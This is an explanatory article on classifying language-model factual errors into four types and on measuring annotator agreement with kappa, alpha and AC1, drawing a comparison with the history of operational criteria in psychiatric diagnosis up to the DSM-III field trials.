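# Can annotators reliably sort language model factual errors into types?

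## Four kinds of factual error and the problem of telling them apart

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word, and the resulting text can be false. False output is usually called "hallucination", a term that covers both inventing a court case and naming a former head of government as the current one. Researchers who want to count or repair these errors have therefore sorted them into types. Annotators do much of this sorting by reading model outputs and labelling what is wrong with them. Two annotators may label the same error differently, and even when they agree, the label may not correspond to anything that happened inside the model.

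Four types recur in law, journalism and machine-learning research, though not always under the same names: fabrication, misgrounding, context misreading and outdated fact.

### The four categories

Fabrication is the assertion of a person, event, source or detail that does not exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that no court ever issued, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's running database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, had logged 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026, typically involving fake citations. Lawyers and journalists already had words for making things up, but researchers have since divided the category more finely. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif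 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 4,000 model answers to Arabic questions, separates fabricated entities, sources, events and explanations.

Misgrounding means citing a real source for a claim that the source does not support. The term comes from Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, who tested AI research tools sold to lawyers and scored each answer for correctness (whether it was true and relevant) and groundedness (whether the cited documents supported it). In their example, an answer says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on police interrogation. The claim is true and the case is real, but the case has nothing to do with marriage. Magesh and colleagues scored groundedness only for correct answers, whereas the broader definition above also covers false claims.

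Context misreading means contradicting or distorting text that the user or the system supplied with the question. It is the oldest of the four kinds. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2019 work on machine translation, where "hallucination" meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Research on automatic summaries then adopted the idea. In the paper's example, a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, and a model writes in its summary that revenue exceeded them.

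An outdated fact is a formerly true statement presented as current. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's summary of its part in an international study, gives the example of an assistant naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) lists out-of-date information among 38 "failure modes", drawn from more than 3,000 answers that 22 public broadcasters evaluated in mid-2025.

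Machine-learning taxonomies tend to be vaguer about time. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) illustrates its "temporal disorientation" class with the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won the prize, so the claim was never true and is an ordinary error that includes a date.

### Two older divisions

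The older schemes divide errors into two types, intrinsic and extrinsic. According to Liu and colleagues, this distinction became standard with a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. An intrinsic error contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic error adds something the source neither confirms nor denies. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine makes an intrinsic error. A summary adding that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine makes an extrinsic one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, states explicitly that extrinsic additions can be accurate.

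The other division separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a recent survey, still organises its discussion around this division. A factuality error conflicts with what is known about the world, while a faithfulness error departs from the prompt or the text supplied with it. The claim that Charles Lindbergh was the first person on the moon is a factuality error even without a source text to compare it with, and the summary about the rejected vaccine is a faithfulness error. This division cuts across the first, because a factuality error may be intrinsic or extrinsic.

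The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed between papers. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the 2025 benchmark HalluLens redefined "extrinsic" to mean unsupported by the model's training data rather than by a source text. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, adopt the training-data meaning and credit it to the survey by Ji and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite for the source-text meaning. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) defines intrinsic errors by their cause, a misalignment between the model's learned representations and the facts. The Lindbergh claim is extrinsic under the HalluLens definition and most naturally intrinsic under the one in *Unmasking Hallucinations*. Under the source-text definition it is neither, because there is no source. An annotator could apply the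 source-text definition by comparing a summary with its article, but could not apply a definition based on learned representations just by reading an answer.

Hajji and colleagues also object to the split between faithfulness and factuality because it confuses where an error comes from with the test that exposes it. In their example, a supplied passage dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. The objection holds if the two terms are mutually exclusive categories, but it is much weaker if they are separate tests applied to every answer, since the Google answer passes the factuality test and fails the faithfulness test. Their proposed replacement has the same problem, because it defines intrinsic errors by a contradiction visible in the text but extrinsic errors by their cause, a gap in the model's knowledge.

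### Four comparisons

Liu and colleagues argue that judging an output false always presupposes a reference world *W* (whatever counts as the truth for this task), a view *V* (the part of that world the model had access to) and a conflict policy *P* (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). Given an input *x*, an annotator breaks the output into separate claims and assigns each claim *c* a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, relative to *W* and *P*. They call the output a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

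An annotator's verdict on a response can depend on the reference used to check it. In their example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model responds that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would mark this as an error because it contradicts the prompt, while someone who works on general question answering would mark it correct.

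The four categories differ in what the model's output is compared with, as the table shows. The table uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in their source-text sense.

| Category | What the annotator compares the claim with | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Faithfulness or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The world: does the thing exist? | Extrinsic, where a source text is silent about it | Factuality |
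| Misgrounding | The cited source | Either, since the source may contradict the claim or merely lack it | Faithfulness if the source came with the prompt; otherwise no clear place |
| Context misreading | The supplied text | Intrinsic where it contradicts the text; some distortions are harder to place | Faithfulness |
| Outdated fact | The world on the date of the question | Depends on whether a supplied text gives the newer fact | Factuality |

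A single claim can fail several comparisons at once. Yezza and colleagues state that their failure modes are not mutually exclusive, and court records also show different types of error occurring together. For *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025, Charlotin records four instances of fabricated case law, four of misrepresented case law and one reliance on repealed law. These could still be nine separate mistakes in one set of filings, each with one proper label. Annotators could then mark each wrong stretch of text and label it separately. A single claim that fits several labels is harder to classify.

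### The chief executive

Suppose a company replaced its chief executive, A, with B in March 2026. In December 2026 a user gives a language model the press release announcing the change and asks who runs the company. The model answers that A does and cites the release.

A ran the company until March, so naming A is an outdated fact. The answer also contradicts the attached release, which names B, so it is a context misreading. Because the answer cites that release and the release does not support the claim, it is a misgrounding too. Fabrication is the only type that does not apply, since A did hold the job and the release is a real document. In the older terminology, the error is intrinsic and is a failure of both faithfulness and factuality.

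In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the claim "A is chief executive" is false whether *W* is the press release or the world in December 2026. The release and the world agree, so the conflict policy doesn't apply. The answer is therefore indisputably false, but its error type is open because the two references agree. In the Google example, by contrast, the passage and the world disagreed, and the answer matched only one of them.

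The answer would get different labels under different existing schemes. Magesh and colleagues would code it simply as incorrect, since they check citations only for correct answers. Bekhouche and colleagues have no category for outdated facts. An annotator using their scheme could call A an entity error, which is a type of factual contradiction, or a citation mismatch, which belongs to another class.

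A single error can fit more than one type. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. It named Francis, who had died, although the source it cited gave the correct answer, Leo XIV. Yezza and colleagues present this as an example of out-of-date information, but by their own definitions it fits equally well under "lack of fidelity to sources" or under the category for sources that do not support the claim. Another of their examples involves only outdated information. Asked about NATO, Microsoft's Copilot answered that Sweden had not yet joined, and accurately cited a 2023 article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Sweden joined in 2024.

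The chief executive answer could have come from either of two errors, and both would produce the same words and the same citation. The model may have misread the release. Such announcements usually name both people, often in one sentence, and a model could mistake the departing executive for the arriving one. Or the model may have processed the release correctly but overridden it with a stored fact, because its training text contained years of articles naming A as chief executive. Liu and colleagues point out that even with perfect retrieval a model may misinterpret a document or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues raise the same concern about law, where a model may have seen far more text stating a general rule than text stating the exception in the document before it.

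Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that such taxonomies classify the text, because each category describes a relation between an output and some reference. They object that these taxonomies leave out the reader. The taxonomies also leave out the model's internal process.

### What depends on the labels

Error counts depend on how errors are defined. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and by that definition the legal tools they tested in 2024 hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. LexisNexis, which sells one of the tools, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That claim can be true only if "hallucination-free" means that the linked document exists. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every query would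 meet that standard.

Breakdowns by type are less robust than totals. The EBU (2025), the association of public broadcasters that ran the news study with the BBC, reported that 20% of answers had major accuracy issues, "including hallucinated details and outdated information", which combines two of the four categories in one figure. Bekhouche and colleagues report the types separately. Their annotators marked 2,419 wrong spans, or stretches of text, in 1,789 answers, and the corpus classes 58.9% of these spans as factual contradiction, 27.4% as context inconsistency and 11.1% as factual fabrication. "Context inconsistency" in this scheme includes wrong citations and claims that the annotators' reference works did not support. It does not measure how often the model misread a passage, because the model answered from memory and had no passage to read. The category accounts for 60.9% of the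 wrong spans on Islamic knowledge, where answers rely heavily on verse and source references, so classifying citations differently would change the whole breakdown.

The labels also affect the choice of remedy. Liu and colleagues sort remedies by the part of the judgement they act on. Better retrieval changes what the model has access to, outside checkers and training to abstain change how the system tests or expresses claims, and other training changes what the model has learned. A newer article would probably have been enough to fix Copilot's answer about NATO. In the chief executive case, the newer document was already attached, so an engineer who saw the label "outdated fact" and improved the search engine would not have fixed the error. The engineer would need to improve how the model handles documents if it misread the release, or make it give supplied text priority over stored facts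 if it overrode the release. Cossio holds that different types of error often stem from different mechanisms and so need different remedies. Temporal errors, for instance, may come from old training data. This is a reasonable conjecture, but Cossio draws it from other people's work without testing it, and the chief executive case shows how a temporal error could come from poor reading instead.

Developers also use the labels to train automatic classifiers. FavaBench, a 2024 collection of errors marked and labeled by type, came with models trained to detect and edit such errors. Bekhouche and colleagues release 1,600 of their 4,000 items for training and use another 1,600 as the official test in a public competition, though its tasks include finding and explaining errors as well as judging whether an answer contains one. A classifier trained on error types learns whatever convention the annotators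 followed in doubtful cases, or learns from inconsistent labels if they followed none.

Evaluations of detectors also depend on error types, though less obviously. Hajji and colleagues tested detection methods on six open models and found that one popular method, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, works for extrinsic errors and generally fails on intrinsic ones. But they assigned the types by dataset, counting errors on questions with an attached passage as intrinsic and errors on questions about Wikipedia facts or invented entities as extrinsic. Under this scheme, the chief executive answer would count as intrinsic because a document was attached, even if the document had no influence on the answer.

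Labels are reliable if people working independently, with the same answer and the same documents, assign the same category. Researchers measure this with statistics such as kappa, which correct for agreement expected by chance. The kind of validity at issue here is whether a category identifies a mechanism, the process in the model that produced the error. Labels that vary between annotators are poor evidence about mechanisms, even if the mechanisms are distinct. But annotators can also agree only because a rule tells them which label to use. Under a rule that supplied text always takes precedence, every annotator would label the chief executive answer a context misreading without knowing whether the model had misread the release or overridden it.

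## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators who independently sort the same errors is raw or observed agreement, the share of errors that both assigned to the same type. But annotators who cannot tell the types apart will still agree some of the time. If there are two types and each annotator chooses by tossing a coin, they will agree on about half the errors, and if both choose the same label nearly every time, they will agree on far more. Kappa and similar statistics correct for chance agreement, but chance can be defined in more than one way, and the same set of labels can score close to 0 under one definition and above 0.7 under another.

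### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two annotators who each give every item one label. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, a benchmark of unsupported claims by models that process audio, write it as

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To get *p*ₑ, Cohen imagined that both annotators hand out labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. If one uses a label on 30% of items and the other on 20%, they will coincide on that label 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). Adding up these products over all the labels gives *p*ₑ. Kappa is then the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse.

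Here are two invented sets of 100 errors, each of which the annotators sorted into outdated facts and context misreadings.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose outdated fact | 40 | 78 |
| Both chose context misreading | 40 | 2 |
| Only annotator 1 chose context misreading | 10 | 10 |
| Only annotator 2 chose context misreading | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
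| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The annotators disagreed on 20 of the 100 errors in each set, so observed agreement is 0.80 in both. In the balanced set, each annotator used each label 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. In the skewed set, each annotator chose outdated fact 88 times and context misreading 12 times, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.7888, and kappa is 0.0112 / 0.2112, or about 0.05.

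### More annotators, missing labels and several labels at once

Joseph Fleiss extended chance-corrected agreement to more than two annotators in 1971. For each item, Fleiss' kappa computes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three people label an error "outdated", "outdated" and "misreading", one pair in three agrees. The average over all items is the observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all annotators' labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies.

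Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of annotators and for items that some of them skipped. It also lets the researcher decide how serious each disagreement is, which is useful for ordered labels such as "minor" and "major". In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters graded AI models for satellite data on several scales. When they disagreed about ease of access, their ratings were always one level apart. A version of kappa that weights disagreements by their squared distance was 0.912, higher than ordinary kappa on the same scores. The four types of factual error have no natural order, so a researcher would have to justify counting some confusions between them as only partial disagreements.

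Alpha can also compare whole sets of labels, which helps with errors that fit several types. For the answer that named the former chief executive and cited the release announcing the successor, one annotator might tick outdated fact, context misreading and misgrounding, while another ticks only context misreading. They agree on two of the four boxes, since both ticked context misreading and both left fabrication blank. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, call the share of matching boxes Hamming agreement, which is 0.5 here. If boxes that both annotators left blank don't count, they agree on one of three, or 0.33.

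Menzner and Leidner show that with complete data, alpha and the pooled kappa differ only by a small correction for sample size. Alpha also drops in the skewed set, to 0.06, compared with 0.60 in the balanced set.

### Rare categories

If two people each assigned 12 "context misreading" labels at random among 100 errors, they would agree on 1.44 of those labels on average. The annotators of the skewed set agreed on 2. They agreed on "outdated fact" 78 times, against 77.44 expected by chance. Their 80% agreement is therefore almost exactly what they would have reached by labelling most errors "outdated fact" and guessing which ones were context misreadings. In that sense the low kappa is correct, because the labels contain hardly any evidence that these annotators can recognise a context misreading.

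Kappa is also more sensitive to a few changed labels in the skewed set. If each annotator had changed one label among the 20 disputed errors to context misreading, matching the other's choice, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.20 in the skewed set but only from 0.60 to 0.64 in the balanced set.

Kappa can fall sharply when one category is rare, even if the judges are as accurate as before. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model to pick relevant abstracts for a literature review and compared its choices with a human coder's. Kappa is calculated the same way for a person and a model as for two people. On a test set of 56 abstracts, 17 of them relevant, the two agreed 94.6% of the time and kappa was 0.875. On the remaining 8,277 abstracts, of which the human had accepted only 34, they agreed 86.4%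 of the time and kappa was 0.045. The model did somewhat worse on the larger set, but even if it had kept its test-set accuracy on both relevant and irrelevant abstracts, kappa would have been only about 0.12.

Two human annotators can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts rated model-written summaries of 28 legal issues from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, the experts gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s.

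Kappa is zero when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other does not, however often the two agree. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) describes two clinicians who assessed eight patients for avoidant personality disorder. One clinician found it in none of the patients, and the other found it in one. They agreed on seven of the eight patients, but chance agreement was also seven in eight because the first clinician always answered no. Kappa's numerator is observed agreement minus chance agreement, so kappa was zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that collects AI harms from social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for the same reason.

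If both judges give every item the same single label, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. Researchers report this case differently. Wongpakaran and colleagues list a kappa of 1.000 for narcissistic personality disorder, which neither clinician diagnosed in any of the 19 patients. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* gives 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. Piccioli and colleagues leave the cell blank, which is the only one of these three choices consistent with the formula.

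### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet, a co-author of the personality disorder study, thinks the problem is how kappa calculates chance agreement. In Gwet's account, a rater guesses only when unsure how to classify something, so only some labels can produce chance agreement, but kappa calculates it from all of them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the objection as being that kappa treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random.

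Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa except for the chance term. For two categories, this term is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that received one of the labels. The term is largest, at 0.5, when both labels are equally common, and it shrinks as one of them becomes rare. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it cannot exceed 0.5 with more categories either. The balanced set scores 0.60 on both AC1 and kappa. The skewed set scores 0.75 on AC1, so AC1 ranks the two sets in the opposite order from kappa.

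Wongpakaran and colleagues see it as an advantage that AC1 stays close to raw agreement when a condition is rare. AC1 was 0.858 for the eight patients. But this is an advantage only if raw agreement is informative. Two annotators who labelled at random, each choosing context misreading 12% of the time, would score about 0.73 on AC1, so the skewed set's 0.75 is barely better than chance. Menzner and Leidner found the same problem in simulations. When annotators ignored the items and applied each label 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53 while the pooled kappa stayed near 0.

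Long lists of categories make this worse. In a small worked example, Menzner and Leidner took four news sentences that three annotators had labelled from a list of 31 types of bias. The pooled kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.90. Dropping the 20 types the annotators had never used left kappa unchanged but cut AC1 to 0.65. Given how often the annotators used each label, AC1 on the full list could not have fallen below 0.83 even if they had disagreed as much as possible.

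In 2002, Helena Kraemer and colleagues defended kappa by arguing, roughly, that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population.

Reliability measures how well judges tell cases apart, and a sample of near-identical cases gives them little to distinguish. A kappa of 0 from eight patients therefore does not show whether clinicians can recognise avoidant personality disorder.

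AC1 is more misleading than kappa about whether people can distinguish types of error, since it can be high when they cannot. But kappa is not sufficient on its own either. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it alongside raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one other coefficient. Agreement on each label separately is also informative. In the skewed set, when one annotator chose outdated fact, the other did too 89% of the time, but for context misreading the figure was 17%.

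### Four choices that move the figure

Merging two categories removes every disagreement between them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two annotators sort 100 model responses to personal dilemmas into five verdicts about who was at fault. The annotators agreed on 66.1% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.57. When the researchers reduced the verdicts to whether the narrator was implicated, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76.

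Merging categories can also lower kappa. Suppose two annotators label 100 errors. They agree on 45 outdated facts and 45 context misreadings, and in the other 10 cases one says fabrication where the other says outdated fact, five each way. Kappa is 0.82. If outdated facts and context misreadings are merged into one category, the annotators still agree on 90 errors, but kappa falls to −0.05. They never agreed on a fabrication, and kappa no longer reflects how well they told outdated facts from context misreadings. Kappa for merged categories, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about agreement on the finer ones.

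Soi and colleagues told annotators to check each response claim by claim but to record one verdict for the whole response. Two annotators can therefore give the same verdict while objecting to different claims. If they must also name an error type, they have to choose which error to classify when a response contains two. Labelling individual spans of text avoids this, but then annotators have to agree on where each error begins and ends.

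Measured agreement depends on the unit being compared. If one annotator marks 6 words of a 200-word answer and another marks those 6 and 6 more, they agree completely that the answer contains an error, but they don't agree at all if a match requires identical spans. Word by word, they agree on 97% of the text, mostly words that neither marked, and kappa is 0.65. The result also depends on how scores are averaged. In the Italian tax study, one expert found 78.7% of the legal issues that the other had listed when Piccioli and colleagues pooled all the court judgments, but 91.3% when they calculated the percentage for each judgment and then averaged.

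Agreement on type is sometimes scored only on the spans that both annotators marked as errors, which leaves out their disagreements about whether an error exists. If two annotators each mark 80 spans, with 60 in common, and give the same type to 54 of those 60, their agreement on type is 90%. But they marked 100 different spans between them, and agreed on both the existence and the type of the error in only 54.

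Piccioli and colleagues' results have a similar structure. Their experts produced two lists of legal issues from the same 20 judgments, one with 47 issues and the other with 37. All 37 matched issues on the longer list, which gives an F1 score (twice the number of shared items, divided by the combined length of the two lists) of 88.1%. F1 was 97.1% for the citations relevant to each issue, but the experts compared citations only within 28 issues that the model had extracted and the experts had confirmed. This restriction is reasonable if the aim is to test the categories rather than the annotators' ability to spot errors. However, it probably makes the categories look more reliable than they are, because errors that only one person noticed are likely to be harder to classify too.

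**Measuring before or after discussion.** Annotators often settle their disagreements to produce a final set of labels. Agreement measured after that is close to perfect by design, so it is not evidence of reliability. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports agreement from before its two annotators reached consensus. Discussion is harmless if it concerns material that isn't used to measure agreement. Piccioli and colleagues' experts discussed 10 judgments, labelled 10 more separately, compared notes, and wrote their final guidelines. After that, they independently annotated 20 other judgments to measure agreement.

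### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "good". The most common scale is Landis and Koch's, although they acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Wongpakaran and colleagues present it alongside scales by Altman and Fleiss. Krippendorff's stricter rule, for alpha, is to rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and not use data below 0.667. The psychiatrists who ran the field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual, were more lenient and called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

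| Value | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss | Krippendorff | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Slight | Poor | Poor | Do not use | Unacceptable |
| 0.30 | Fair | Fair | Poor | Do not use | Questionable |
| 0.45 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good | Do not use | Good |
| 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good | Do not use | Very good |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Good | Excellent | Tentative conclusions only | Very good |

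The balanced set's kappa of 0.60 is therefore moderate, very good or unusable, depending on the scale. The scales disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Krippendorff was advising researchers on when to trust coded data, while the DSM-5 group was judging diagnoses that clinicians make from separate interviews with a patient, whose account may change between interviews. Annotators who label errors all read the same fixed text, so the DSM-5 bands are probably too generous for error types.

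The choice of coefficient can also change how the same level of agreement is described. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.752. Wongpakaran and colleagues apply the Landis and Koch bands to both statistics, so such a result is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects this use of the scale because values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable. In Yamoah and colleagues' screening of the 8,277 abstracts, the kappa of 0.045 would be "slight" and the AC1 of 0.843 "almost perfect". The human had accepted 31 of the more than 1,100 abstracts that the model had selected.

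## What operational criteria did for psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists struggled with unreliable labels decades before anyone sorted the errors of language models. Few mental disorders have a blood test or scan that settles the diagnosis, so clinicians infer them from what patients say and do. In the 1970s American psychiatrists began to write operational criteria, which specify the observations that must be present or absent before a clinician assigns a category. They hoped that clinicians who followed the same rules would reach the same diagnosis, and that researchers could then study causes in consistent groups of patients. Agreement was higher in some of the trials that followed, though probably by less than the early reports suggested, and progress on causes has been much slower.

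### Disagreement before the criteria

In the 1960s, hospitals in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than hospitals in London, where manic-depressive illness was the more common diagnosis. To find out whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed, the US–UK Diagnostic Project examined patients in both cities using semi-structured interviews, ratings of videotapes and hospital case records. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that the researchers traced the large discrepancies to inconsistent diagnostic methods. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the New York patients who were diagnosed with schizophrenia.

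Psychiatrists also disagreed with one another. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis 54% of the time, a higher rate than in comparable earlier studies. Agreement rose to 81% when both psychiatrists said they were certain, so they evidently had some sense of which cases were doubtful.

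In their 1992 book *The Selling of DSM*, the social welfare scholars Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins distinguish two sources of disagreement between clinicians. Information variance arises when clinicians ask different questions or a patient gives them different answers. Criterion variance arises when clinicians disagree about which facts matter and which category those facts indicate. In a 1962 companion paper, Ward, Beck and colleagues attributed very few of the disagreements they studied to patients who changed their accounts and most to the classification itself, which was encouraging because a committee can rewrite a classification.

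Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) greatly strengthened the case for rewriting the diagnostic manual. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, they recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas. Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, report that the kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across 18 diagnostic categories, with a mean of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss considered reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. They rated schizophrenia "no better than fair" and most of the rest poor.

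### How the criteria worked

The official American manual at the time was the second edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-II). Spitzer (1989), in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, recalls that it offered only general and often vague descriptions of each disorder. Clinicians judged how well a patient matched the description.

A group at Washington University in St. Louis had already started on an alternative. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) reconstructs the group's work, partly from the memory of Muñoz, who was a member. In 1967 John Feighner, a psychiatrist in training, proposed a review of the best papers on diagnosis. His senior colleagues, led by Eli Robins, welcomed the idea, but at the first meeting the group agreed that existing concepts were often incomplete or vague, and the review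 gradually became a set of new criteria. For about nine months the group took one disorder at a time, discussed the papers containing the original criteria, and revised those criteria by consensus. The six members published criteria for 14 disorders in 1972.

The rules for schizophrenia show how the method works:

- **Inclusion.** The patient must have delusions, hallucinations or thought disorder (speech too disorganised to follow).
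- **Duration.** Symptoms must have lasted at least six months, without a return to the patient's earlier level of functioning.
- **Exclusion.** The patient must not have had depressive or manic symptoms severe enough to qualify as a mood disorder.

A previously well man might arrive at a hospital after two months of frantic activity and almost no sleep, convinced that he is about to become president. Using DSM-II, a clinician who focused on the delusion could diagnose schizophrenia, while one who focused on the energy could diagnose mania. The Feighner criteria exclude schizophrenia, both because two months is too short and because he has manic symptoms. The two clinicians would now agree, but they would know no more about why he became ill.

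Each rule reflected someone's theory of the disorder. Robins regarded schizophrenia as a deteriorating illness and thought its course mattered much more than the kind of delusions, which also occur in severe mood disorders. This was the reason for the six-month requirement. Robins also distrusted "flat affect", an apparent lack of emotion, and considered it mostly the examiner's impression. For obsessive-compulsive neurosis, the group excluded patients whose obsessions occurred in the setting of depression or schizophrenia, which settled in advance how to classify someone who fit two descriptions.

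The criteria for depression required a minimum number of symptoms. Feighner relied heavily on a 1957 paper by Cassidy and colleagues, which required six symptoms out of ten. The St. Louis group added guilt, merged loss of appetite with loss of weight, and dropped constipation because most constipated people are not depressed. They required five symptoms out of eight. When a researcher later asked Cassidy why the original threshold was six, Cassidy replied, "It sounded about right." An arbitrary threshold doesn't reduce reliability as long as everyone uses the same one.

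Robert Spitzer, who co-wrote the 1974 paper, then worked with Robins and the psychologist Jean Endicott to revise and extend the rules as the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Spitzer later led the work on DSM-III, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 1980 with criteria for nearly all of its more than 200 disorders. One member of the task force dissented, arguing that operational criteria belonged only in research.

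DSM-III also ranked disorders in a strict hierarchy. If a patient met the criteria for a higher-ranking disorder such as schizophrenia or major depression, the clinician did not add a lower-ranking one such as generalised anxiety disorder, on the reasoning that the more severe illness would account for the milder symptoms. Later editions removed most of these exclusions, which complicates every comparison between the DSM-III trials and newer ones.

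### The DSM-III trial

*DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported the first phase of testing, which covered 281 adult patients. Pairs of clinicians diagnosed each patient after interviewing them either jointly or separately. For the main clinical disorders, which DSM-III placed on "axis I", overall kappa was 0.78 after joint interviews and 0.66 after separate ones. For axis II, which held personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, kappa was 0.61 after joint interviews and 0.54 after separate ones.

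Joint interviews remove most information variance, because both clinicians hear the same answers. They may also inflate agreement, since one clinician's questions can reveal the diagnosis they suspect to the other. Separate interviews are closer to what happens when a patient changes doctors. Labeling a fixed text is more like a joint interview, but without the hints from a colleague's questions.

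The developers of DSM-III described its reliability as "far greater" than that of DSM-II. Critics of the evidence pointed out that participating clinicians chose which patients to evaluate, and that the organisers trusted them to diagnose independently and send in every result. A clinician who picks clear cases, or who has already discussed a patient with a colleague, will produce a higher kappa.

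Many diagnoses also had fewer than six patients, and the reports gave no confidence intervals. Kirk and Kutchins point out that six of the 13 axis I kappas for children were a perfect 1.0. Three of those six came from a single patient each, one from two patients and two from four.

The kappas also measured agreement on broad classes of disorder, so they give little information about agreement on the categories within each class. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder, the trial counted them as agreeing because both had chosen a personality disorder.

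Even a real improvement would not have shown that the criteria caused it. Spitzer, Forman and Nee suggested the criteria as one of several possible causes, along with changes in the classification, the separation of axis I from axis II, and more systematic descriptions of disorders. Kirk and Kutchins add that no study compared DSM-III directly with its predecessors. A good test would have had some clinicians diagnose patients using DSM-II and others diagnose the same patients using DSM-III.

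Spitzer and colleagues had some good replies. The clinicians in the trial worked in ordinary clinical settings and used their usual interviews rather than a research script, so the agreement did not depend on laboratory conditions. In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), Spitzer, Williams and Endicott still cited the 0.66 from separate interviews as proof of what clinicians could achieve in practice. Spitzer also reported considerably better agreement with the Research Diagnostic Criteria, a separate set of rules, than earlier studies had found.

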